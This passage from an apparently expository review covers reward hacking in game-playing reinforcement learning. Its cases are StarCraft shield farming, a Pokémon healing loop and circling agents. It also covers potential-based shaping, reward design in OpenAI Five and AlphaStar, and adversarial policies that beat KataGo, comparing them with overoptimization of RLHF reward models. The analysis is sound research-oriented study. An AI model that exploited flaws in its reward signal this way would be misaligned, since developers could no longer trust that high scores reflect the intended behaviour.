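When designers add extra rewards, they create more opportunities for farming. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) state in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* that the goal in the StarCraft battles is to win as often as possible. To help agents learn, the usual reward also gives points for damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the rewards as 1 for each point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning.

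Some enemy soldiers have shields that recharge when nobody attacks them. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to repeatedly damage these shields and let them recharge instead of killing the enemies. If a shield holds 50 points, depleting it four extra times earns as much reward as winning. Battles have a time limit, and reaching it counts as a defeat, so agents could not do this forever, but they could still earn a lot of reward first.

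Dharna and colleagues say that the researchers patched the exploit, but the fix may have been incomplete. *SMAClite* (2023) notes that the reward is scaled so that the total for a battle should be at most 20, but it can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. A total above 20 in a training log is therefore a reason to watch the battle.

### Flowers and healing in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red takes many hours to play, and an agent that presses buttons at random will almost never reach a major goal. Peter Whidden therefore rewarded his agent for seeing new things. His program stored shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent when the current screen did not closely match any of them.

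The reward for new screens helped the agent leave the first room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that this area had moving water, flowers and people walking around, and that their random combinations kept producing screens the program counted as new. The agent could earn the reward more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town. After Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore.

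Whidden later worked on a more systematic study, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rewarded agents for completing events, visiting new places, reaching higher levels and regaining health, then removed one reward at a time and retrained. The table shows the effect of the healing reward for three starting Pokémon, with Cerulean City, a town about halfway through the task, as a measure of progress.

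| Starting Pokémon | Healing reward | Heals per game | Games that reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | Yes | 13 | 85% |
| Squirtle | No | 1 | 91% |
| Charmander | Yes | 26 | 53% |
| Charmander | No | 3 | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 9 | 26% |

The agent received a reward each time its Bulbasaur recovered health. Bulbasaur has an attack that drains health from its opponent, and the agent used it against wild Zubats, which drain health too. Each kept regaining health from the other, so the battle went on almost endlessly and the agent kept receiving rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing center and received another reward.

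The healing reward helped Squirtle agents, which beat the second gym leader in 27% of games with it and 7% without it. Each figure averages five training runs, which often differed widely. The same formula trapped an agent with a different Pokémon, so the designers could not have judged it by reading the formula alone. Pleines and colleagues had similar trouble with the reward for visiting new places. Without it, agents completed none of the study's milestones. When the researchers made it ten times larger, agents did little but explore and beat the first gym leader in 4% of games.

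### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. Because they did not penalize it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles. In another case, designers rewarded simulated soccer players for touching the ball, and one player learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

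Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained such failures and gave a way to avoid them. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state of the game a number, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and has to pay it back when it returns.

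Suppose a bicycle rides in a loop through three places with potentials 0, 1 and 2. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards are +1, +1 and −2, which add up to zero. With γ = 0.99, they are 0.99, 0.98 and −2. The second reward comes one step after the first and the third comes two steps after, so discounting all three to the start of the loop gives 0.99, 0.9702 and −1.9602, which also add up to zero.

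This works for any path, because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only the ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If play goes on forever and the potentials stay within bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. In a game that ends, the designer makes this term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so every strategy's total changes by the same amount and the best strategy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse strategy look best.

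The healing and shield rewards were not potential-based, because each rewarded a change without penalizing its reversal. Pleines and colleagues rewarded the agent when its Pokémon regained health but did not penalize it when they lost health. The StarCraft reward function gave reward for damaging a shield but subtracted none when the shield recharged. Under a potential-based version of either reward, the agent would have earned nothing extra from each cycle of loss and recovery.

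Potential-based shaping could not have fixed CoastRunners, however, because it preserves whatever strategy the original reward favors, and the original reward favored circling. OpenAI would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. It could then have used progress along the course as a potential to make learning easier.

The guarantee also applies only to the best strategy, which real agents may never find. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work on robots has used simpler shaping without any guarantee. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, also trained partly on pseudo-rewards.

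Many algorithms store Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The designer's hint therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct. An agent with an ordinary shaped reward keeps receiving the hint throughout training, so it never learns if the hint was wrong.

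### Whether a score is a true reward

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to view these cases. Researchers who use Atari games as a benchmark want to know whether an algorithm can maximize the reward it receives. For them the score is the true reward by definition, and an agent that finds a loophole has done well. For someone who wants a boat to finish a race, the score is a proxy for that goal.

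Both readings are consistent, but only the second is useful for comparing games with chatbots. If a score is true because the benchmark defines success that way, a reward model's score could be true for the same reason, and overoptimization could not exist. People reject that conclusion for chatbots because they can see that the answers have become worse, just as they could see that the boat was on fire. The first reading fits even OpenAI's benchmark poorly, because its purpose was to measure racing performance.

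A game score is still more predictable than a reward model. Karpathy faulted learned rewards for standing in for the real goal and for giving arbitrary high scores to strange inputs. The CoastRunners score had only the first fault. The game's makers had set the value of each target, and it stayed the same however oddly the boat behaved, so a person who knew the rules could in principle have predicted the loop.

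A reward for winning comes closer to what designers want, but it can still leave out things like the margin of victory. A Go program that receives +1 for any win gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by 30. If one move gives it a 99% chance of a tiny win and another a 97% chance of a huge one, it should choose the first. In 2017, AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

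Whether this misses the intent depends on what the program is for. A student who uses it to learn good endgame play may be misled when it gives away points it does not need. For a developer who wants it to win, nothing has gone wrong. The program still achieves the object of the game, whereas the boat never finished its race. The developer could reward larger margins, but then the program would sometimes risk a safe win for a few more points and lose some games as a result.

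## What self-play systems were rewarded for and how their value networks were corrected

AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were rewarded for different things, although accounts of what reinforcement learning has achieved, including the collection by Dharna and colleagues, usually group them together. AlphaGo received reward only for winning. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, also learned from 20 other kinds of reward, and AlphaStar earned extra reward for following human strategies.

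The board-game programs had the simplest rewards. AlphaGo received no reward until the last move of the game (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, kept the same reward (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where draws are possible, and so added a reward of 0 for a draw (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). MuZero, which came next, had to learn how each game works instead of receiving the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

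| Program | Reward for the result | Other rewards | Unintended ways of earning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | +1 win, −1 loss | None | None reported |
| AlphaGo Zero | +1 win, −1 loss | None | None reported |
| AlphaZero | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | None | None reported |
| MuZero, board games | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | None | None reported |
| MuZero, Atari | None | The game's points | None reported |
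| OpenAI Five | 5 for a win | 20 shaped rewards | Heroes crowded into one part of the map |
| AlphaStar | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | Two rewards for matching a human strategy | None reported |

The "none reported" entries are weak evidence that no exploits occurred, because these papers were written to show how well the programs played and do not describe any search for exploits.

Even a reward for winning needs a procedure that decides who won. Human Go players agree at the end which stones are dead, but this scoring is not well defined if a game stops before territorial borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final board, while its official matches used Chinese rules. Silver and colleagues report no harm from the mismatch.

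### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero, so a single reward at the end does little to show which decisions helped. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) therefore also rewarded events that players generally agree are good. The team chose these events at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

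| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Hero dies | −1 | Hero |
| Courier (which carries items) dies | −2 | Team |
| Gaining experience, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Spending gold on items without the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (magic energy), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
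| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Last hit (the killing blow on a minor unit) | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny (killing a friendly unit before the enemy can) | 0.15 | Hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking mega creeps (stronger minor units) | 4 | Team |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
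| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of −0.6, but the kill is still rewarded overall because it also brings a lot of gold and experience. The last hit is also penalized, but is worth about 0.4 overall for the same reason.

Berner and colleagues set the reward for destroying a barracks at 6 and the reward for winning at 5. They multiplied every reward except the one for the game's result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate training. The barracks reward therefore falls to 2.16 (6 × 0.6²) after 20 minutes and about 0.8 after 40.

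They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each Dota hero's own. Without this, two teams could in principle prolong a game and both collect gold, a loophole like the one in Pokémon Red, where Bulbasaur and Zubat kept draining health from each other. After the subtraction, the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero, so the two teams can't both gain.

A third adjustment, team spirit, shared reward among teammates. With team spirit τ, a hero receives

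$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where ρ_i is what the hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, then at τ = 0.3 that hero keeps 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the project, since sharing everything fits the aim of winning as a team but makes it harder for a hero to learn basic skills.

Berner and colleagues modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees do not apply. The health reward is close to potential-based, since losing health takes away the reward a hero got for gaining it. The gold reward is not, because a hero that loses gold keeps the reward for gaining it.

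### Where OpenAI Five's reward and winning came apart

At one stage, all five heroes began staying together in one lane (one of three paths between the bases) and fighting whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving (last row of the table). Agents they later trained without lane assignments did about as well, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

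As with the Road Runner agents that died on purpose, the problem may have come mostly from the learning process. OpenAI Five began training with a horizon of 60 seconds, so a reward one minute away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. By the end of training, the horizon was 14 minutes. In a separate test, giving an already skilled agent a longer horizon raised its win rate.

In the other case, a team member who was debugging the program found that setting 128 parameters to zero, out of roughly 159 million, made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think that training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. The case shows that the reward could fail to reflect a real gain in winning, though it isn't an example of reward hacking.

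In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the shaped reward but reached a rating of 155 on OpenAI's scale, where random play scores 0, a simple handwritten program scores about 100, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. They were surprised that it got so far. The shaped reward may therefore mainly have saved time, though nobody ran the experiment long enough to see whether the agent would catch up.

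OpenAI opened the finished program to the public for four days to see whether people could reliably exploit it. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total, so at least one team won more than once. These teams exploited weaknesses in its play rather than in its reward.

### AlphaStar's rewards for matching human strategies

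AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues did not discount this reward, so a win counted equally however long it took.

Vinyals and colleagues added two pseudo-rewards to make the program try varied strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually get worse at first if it builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps that make aircraft useful. So the main agents earned the pseudo-rewards by following strategies taken from human games.

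One reward compared the order in which the agent built things with a human player's first 20 buildings and units. It used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. The second compared everything the agent had produced during the game with the human's record, using Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. Each reward was active with a probability of 25%, and each had its own value function, separate from the one that predicted the result. (A penalty for departing from the policy trained by imitation also kept human strategies in use.)

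In a simplified version of the training, adding these human strategy records raised the program's Elo rating from 1,400 to 1,540. An agent could have earned pseudo-reward by copying a build order and then losing, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report that any did. The design probably helped prevent this, because an agent could do no better than match the build order exactly, whereas OpenAI Five could keep earning gold for as long as the game lasted. In its rated games against people, AlphaStar chose its own strategy and ranked above 99.8% of players. Its opponents did not know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure whether someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

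### How a value network learns and what search does with it

All of these programs also learned to predict how much reward was still to come. In the board-game programs, the value network made this prediction. It takes a position and outputs a number v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result z, and training changes the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)². If v was 0.8 and the player won, the error is 0.04. If the player lost, it is 3.24, so the correction is much larger.

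The same position may lead to a win in one game and a loss in another. The value of v with the smallest average squared error is the average result. For example, a position that the program wins 65% of the time has an average result of 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.3.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used one network for both values and moves, and trained it to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

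The middle term makes the network's move probabilities **p** more like **π**, the probabilities from the program's search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large.

The search explores possible continuations one at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions already reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the value network rates it, and the search includes this rating in the averages for all the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero repeated this process 1,600 times per move in training and then favored the moves it had explored most.

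Search steers the program toward positions that the value network rates highly, including those it overrates. Averaging limits the damage from isolated errors. If a move leads to 100 positions that are all worth 0.3, and the network rates one of them at 0.9 and the rest correctly, the average is only 0.306. But averaging doesn't help if the network overrates all of them in the same way.

### Training once and training continually

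The version of AlphaGo described in 2016 trained its value network only once. DeepMind first tried training the network on human games, but the network memorized their results, because successive positions in a game differ by just one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training positions.

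After training, AlphaGo's value network was frozen, as reward models usually are, and search optimized against it in every game. But AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from each new position and averaged the result with the network's rating. If the network gave 0.9 and these quick games averaged 0.3, the position scored 0.6. The version that weighted both equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations. This fits the idea that real game results correct some of the network's errors, though the two methods may simply have had different strengths.

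According to Silver and colleagues, DeepMind had already repeated value network training several times for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, using games played by the full program. AlphaGo Zero trained continually on its most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and if it won more than 55%, it replaced that network in generating games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest network.

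AlphaGo Zero's opening moves show that its evaluations could change. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move, which it later abandoned. According to Dharna and colleagues, David Silver told an interviewer that the system rediscovered the standard corner sequences people play, then replaced some with its own.

### The same error in a value network and a reward model

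Suppose a value network scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and rates a position at 0.9 when its true average result is 0.3. The network predicts a 95% chance of winning when the true chance is 65%. The program therefore steers toward the position and plays many games from it.

Suppose too that each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the result. After a win, the estimate rises from 0.9 to 0.91. After a loss, it falls to 0.71. Since 65% of games are wins, the average after one update is 0.84, which is a tenth of the way from 0.9 to 0.3. After n updates the expected estimate is

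$$0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.9^{n}$$

This is about 0.51 after ten updates and 0.37 after twenty. A real network has millions of shared weights and learns less neatly, but its rating moves in the same direction. The more often the program plays toward the position, the more evidence it collects that the rating is wrong.

Suppose a frozen reward model gives an answer 0.9 when people would give it 0.3 on average. The policy learns to write that answer more often, and the reward model still gives it 0.9 however many times the policy is updated. A KL penalty may limit how often the policy writes the answer, but it does not change the score.

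Many RLHF systems also have a value network, which predicts the reward model's score. For an answer that people would score 0.3 but the reward model scores 0.9, the value network may start by predicting 0.3, and training then moves its prediction to 0.9. The learning procedure is the same as in Go, but here it moves the estimate away from the correct value because the reward model's score is wrong.

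Value networks are therefore less like reward models than they look. AlphaGo Zero's value network predicts who will win each game, but the rules determine the winner and would still do so without the network. In RLHF, the reward model's score stands in for the result, so without the model there would be no score to train on.

### What real results fail to correct

Game results correct a value network only for positions that the program reaches, or similar ones. In the example above, suppose the program could instead choose a position that it correctly rates at 0.5. It would switch after about 11 updates, when its estimate for the overrated position had fallen to 0.49, and would then stop learning about that position even though the estimate was still too high.

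Underrated positions are a bigger problem than overrated ones. If a position is worth 0.9 but the network rates it 0.3, the program avoids it and never gets the results that would correct the rating. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to its search and varied its first 30 moves. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, and AlphaStar trained extra agents to find weaknesses in the main ones.

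These measures can't cover every position. AlphaGo Zero played much better than a network trained on human games, but that network was better at predicting the results of professional games than AlphaGo Zero's, which had learned from the kinds of games it played itself. Researchers later beat KataGo, a strong Go program trained by self-play, by leading it into positions it misjudged.

Correction can also be slow or partly circular. In Atari, MuZero's value network did not wait for the end of the game. It learned from the target

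$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

where each u is a reward that the game paid, γ is the discount factor and ν is MuZero's own estimate of what comes after those n steps. If ν is too high, the target is too high as well, until later rewards bring ν down.

AlphaGo Zero had a similar weakness in how it resigned games. To save computation, it resigned when its search rated a game as nearly hopeless. If that rating was wrong, the resulting loss could appear to confirm the mistake. Silver and colleagues checked for this by turning off resignation in 10% of games, and they set the resignation threshold to keep winnable games below 5% of resignations.

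Game results can correct a prediction of reward but not the reward itself. OpenAI Five's value function predicted a shaped reward, which included 6 points for destroying a barracks. Playing more games could improve its estimate of how likely a team was to destroy one, but only the developers could change the 6 points, no matter how many games the team lost.

MuZero helps distinguish the effects of learning a reward from the effects of leaving it uncorrected. It also learned to predict rewards and used those predictions in its search, but training kept adjusting them to match the real rewards from the game. In Go, MuZero matched a program that searched with the exact rules, even when it searched for 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, more search helped a little and then stopped helping, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought might be due to errors in its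 learned model of the games. Neither result shows the decline that people expect from optimizing too hard against a learned reward.

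## Adversarial tests of Go programs trained on wins

Game results correct a Go program's value network only in the kinds of positions its training games reach. Researchers can find out how wrong the network can be elsewhere by training a second program solely to beat the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, much like AlphaZero.

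In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### The attacker's access and training

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but had no access to the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

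The attacker started with random weights and learned from its own moves in these games. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would not make. A random player would almost always lose to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough.

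KataGo can play with its network alone or with search, which researchers measure in visits per move. Each visit adds one position to the search. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

### Passing too early

One attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. It took a corner of the board and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree that these stones were dead and remove them before counting. But the games used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, under which KataGo got no points for territory that still had the attacker's stones in it. KataGo passed without capturing them, the attacker passed too, which ended the game, and the attacker won.

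This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo won only three of another 250 games, but after its last move in every game, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

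The exploit was easy to stop. It no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. (The patch created a new weakness, because in some positions every move except a pass loses stones.)

### Capturing a loop of stones

The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

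In one game that a Go expert on the team analyzed, the attacker set the trap at move 20, and KataGo could have saved its loop at any time until move 189. The expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found a way out. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

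The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. Against the unpatched program with 4,096 visits, which plays far above human level, it won 973 of 1,000. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

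Wang and colleagues estimated that training this attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. The attacker ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a novice on the team beat it.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

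Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which play above human level. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. That attacker won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began adding positions from the loop attack to KataGo's training. About one self-play game in 1,250 started from such a position. By May 2023, the old attacker won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search and none of 400 when it did.

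Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, using about half as much computing as the original attack. The attacker won 188 of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 with 100,000. It still captured loops, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that it had adapted to one opponent's errors without getting better at Go.

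*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was longer training on Wu's positions, which later versions of KataGo had already had. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was to train a program with a different kind of neural network. The table shows some of the results, with earlier ones for comparison.

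| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on Wu's positions, May 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Trained on Wu's positions, December 2023 | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on Wu's positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
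| Trained on Wu's positions, May 2024 | New loop attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained loop attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which involves no loop, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up the capture of one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

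The nine-round defense made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defended KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defense also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in normal play, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues changed the network to test Wu's proposed explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from neighboring points step by step. Wu suggested that as information travels around a loop, the network counts the same liberties several times and so rates the loop as very safe. Wang and colleagues had found evidence that the loop itself matters. When they changed a single stone to break a loop, many versions of KataGo gave a very different evaluation, even though the winner and the best moves stayed the same.

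The new program used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits but lost 78% of games to a retrained loop attack when it used 65,536. The convolutional design therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability, though a deeper transformer might do better. The table's 467% figure is high because the researchers trained this program only briefly, while the attacker's total includes the compute used for the original attack.

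Methods that find weaknesses with fewer resources could let defenders train against more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a game program handles badly. It does not need to train an attacker, and it works with many kinds of program.

### A wrong estimate of who is winning

These results do not show KataGo hacking its reward, because it gained nothing from the games it lost. They are also consistent with Karpathy's claim that the reward in Go is "impossible to game", because the attacker had to win to earn its reward.

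The passing exploit is a slightly less clear case, because human players would have removed the stray stones and declared KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained with the rules it lost under, and that they had configured it to use them. The loop attack does not depend on how stray stones are counted, because the attacker captures the loop during play.

The failure was in KataGo's estimate of who was winning. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the network misjudged the passing games because they were so unlike its self-play games. Their attacker's value network, which had trained on such games, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning when the true rate was 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions if it trains on them. Loops are also very uncommon in normal play.

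KataGo still misjudged new loops after training on loops for more than a year, so rarity does not fully explain its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only against its equal may stop exploring. For example, if both sides rate a loop as safe, neither may try to capture it. The loop then survives, which appears to confirm the rating. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, may work better.

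### Comparison with a frozen reward model

The attacks resemble RLHF with a frozen reward model, because in both cases a training process searches a fixed network for errors to exploit. But KataGo's attacker gets its reward for a real win under the rules of Go, while the policy in RLHF gets its reward directly from the reward model, even for answers that the model wrongly rates highly.

Suppose developers trained a new Go program using KataGo's estimated chance of winning as the reward. The program could earn a reward of 0.99 for building a loop that its opponent was about to capture. KataGo's mistake would then be a mistake in the reward, and training would reinforce building such loops.

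*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the KataGo result to argue that reward models are vulnerable. It rates the risk of exploitation in RLHF as high but calls this rating subjective.

One objection is that an outside attacker differs from a policy that learns from a reward model. Wang and colleagues built their attacker to beat KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to plan its moves, whereas developers don't build a chatbot to defeat its reward model.

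FAR.AI's researchers reply that RLHF trains a policy partly to exploit the reward model, and that the "adversary" may be just the algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights. The policy's task is also easier in one way, because it writes the whole answer and needs only a high score, whereas KataGo's attacker chose only half the moves and had to win under the rules.

This reply shows that a policy has an incentive to exploit errors, but training may not move the policy far enough from its starting point to find the worst ones. KataGo's attacker started from random play, and nothing kept it close to normal Go. An RLHF policy starts as a model of human text, and its training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from that model. The KataGo results are therefore good evidence that serious errors can remain in a network trained on tens of millions of games, but weak evidence about how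 often RLHF policies find such errors.

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that the reward model then needs to be accurate only for the current policy's answers. On this view, a vulnerable reward model mainly means that developers must collect more human comparisons. Someone replied that the number of comparisons could become impractical if people had to correct most errors separately.

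The Go defenses partly support both positions. KataGo learned to resist known attacks with little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But newly trained attackers kept finding loops that worked, even after many corrections. Go researchers could also detect each failure automatically from the game's result, while developers who use RLHF need people to read the answers.

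## Controlled experiments that gave game agents a learned reward

The attacks on KataGo show that a game-playing network can keep serious errors, but not what happens when an agent trains on a network's output as its reward. Several teams have tested this more directly, using games and simulated robots that already had a reward. They hid that reward from the agent and trained it on a learned reward instead. They could then measure how well the agent did by the hidden "true reward", which in Atari games is the game score.

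People had worried about learned rewards before these experiments. In its 2016 post on CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that a neural network trained to do this could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. Karpathy made much the same objection to RLHF in 2024.

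### Comparisons collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games, with the score blacked out and no signal when the agent lost a life or a game ended. The reward model was the average of three networks, and labelers mostly compared pairs of clips on which the three disagreed. In many runs, a program replaced the labelers and always preferred the clip in which the agent scored more, so human misjudgment could not have caused any failures in those runs.

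Agents trained on a reward learned from 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the score with the same algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas labelers rewarded any progress toward passing. A learned reward can therefore help in the same way as a well-shaped reward.

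The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons were accurate, but they covered only the play of agents that had barely begun to learn. Such agents miss most balls, so their clips show many lost points and few won ones. The reward model probably learned from these clips that missing is bad but not that scoring is good.

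### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

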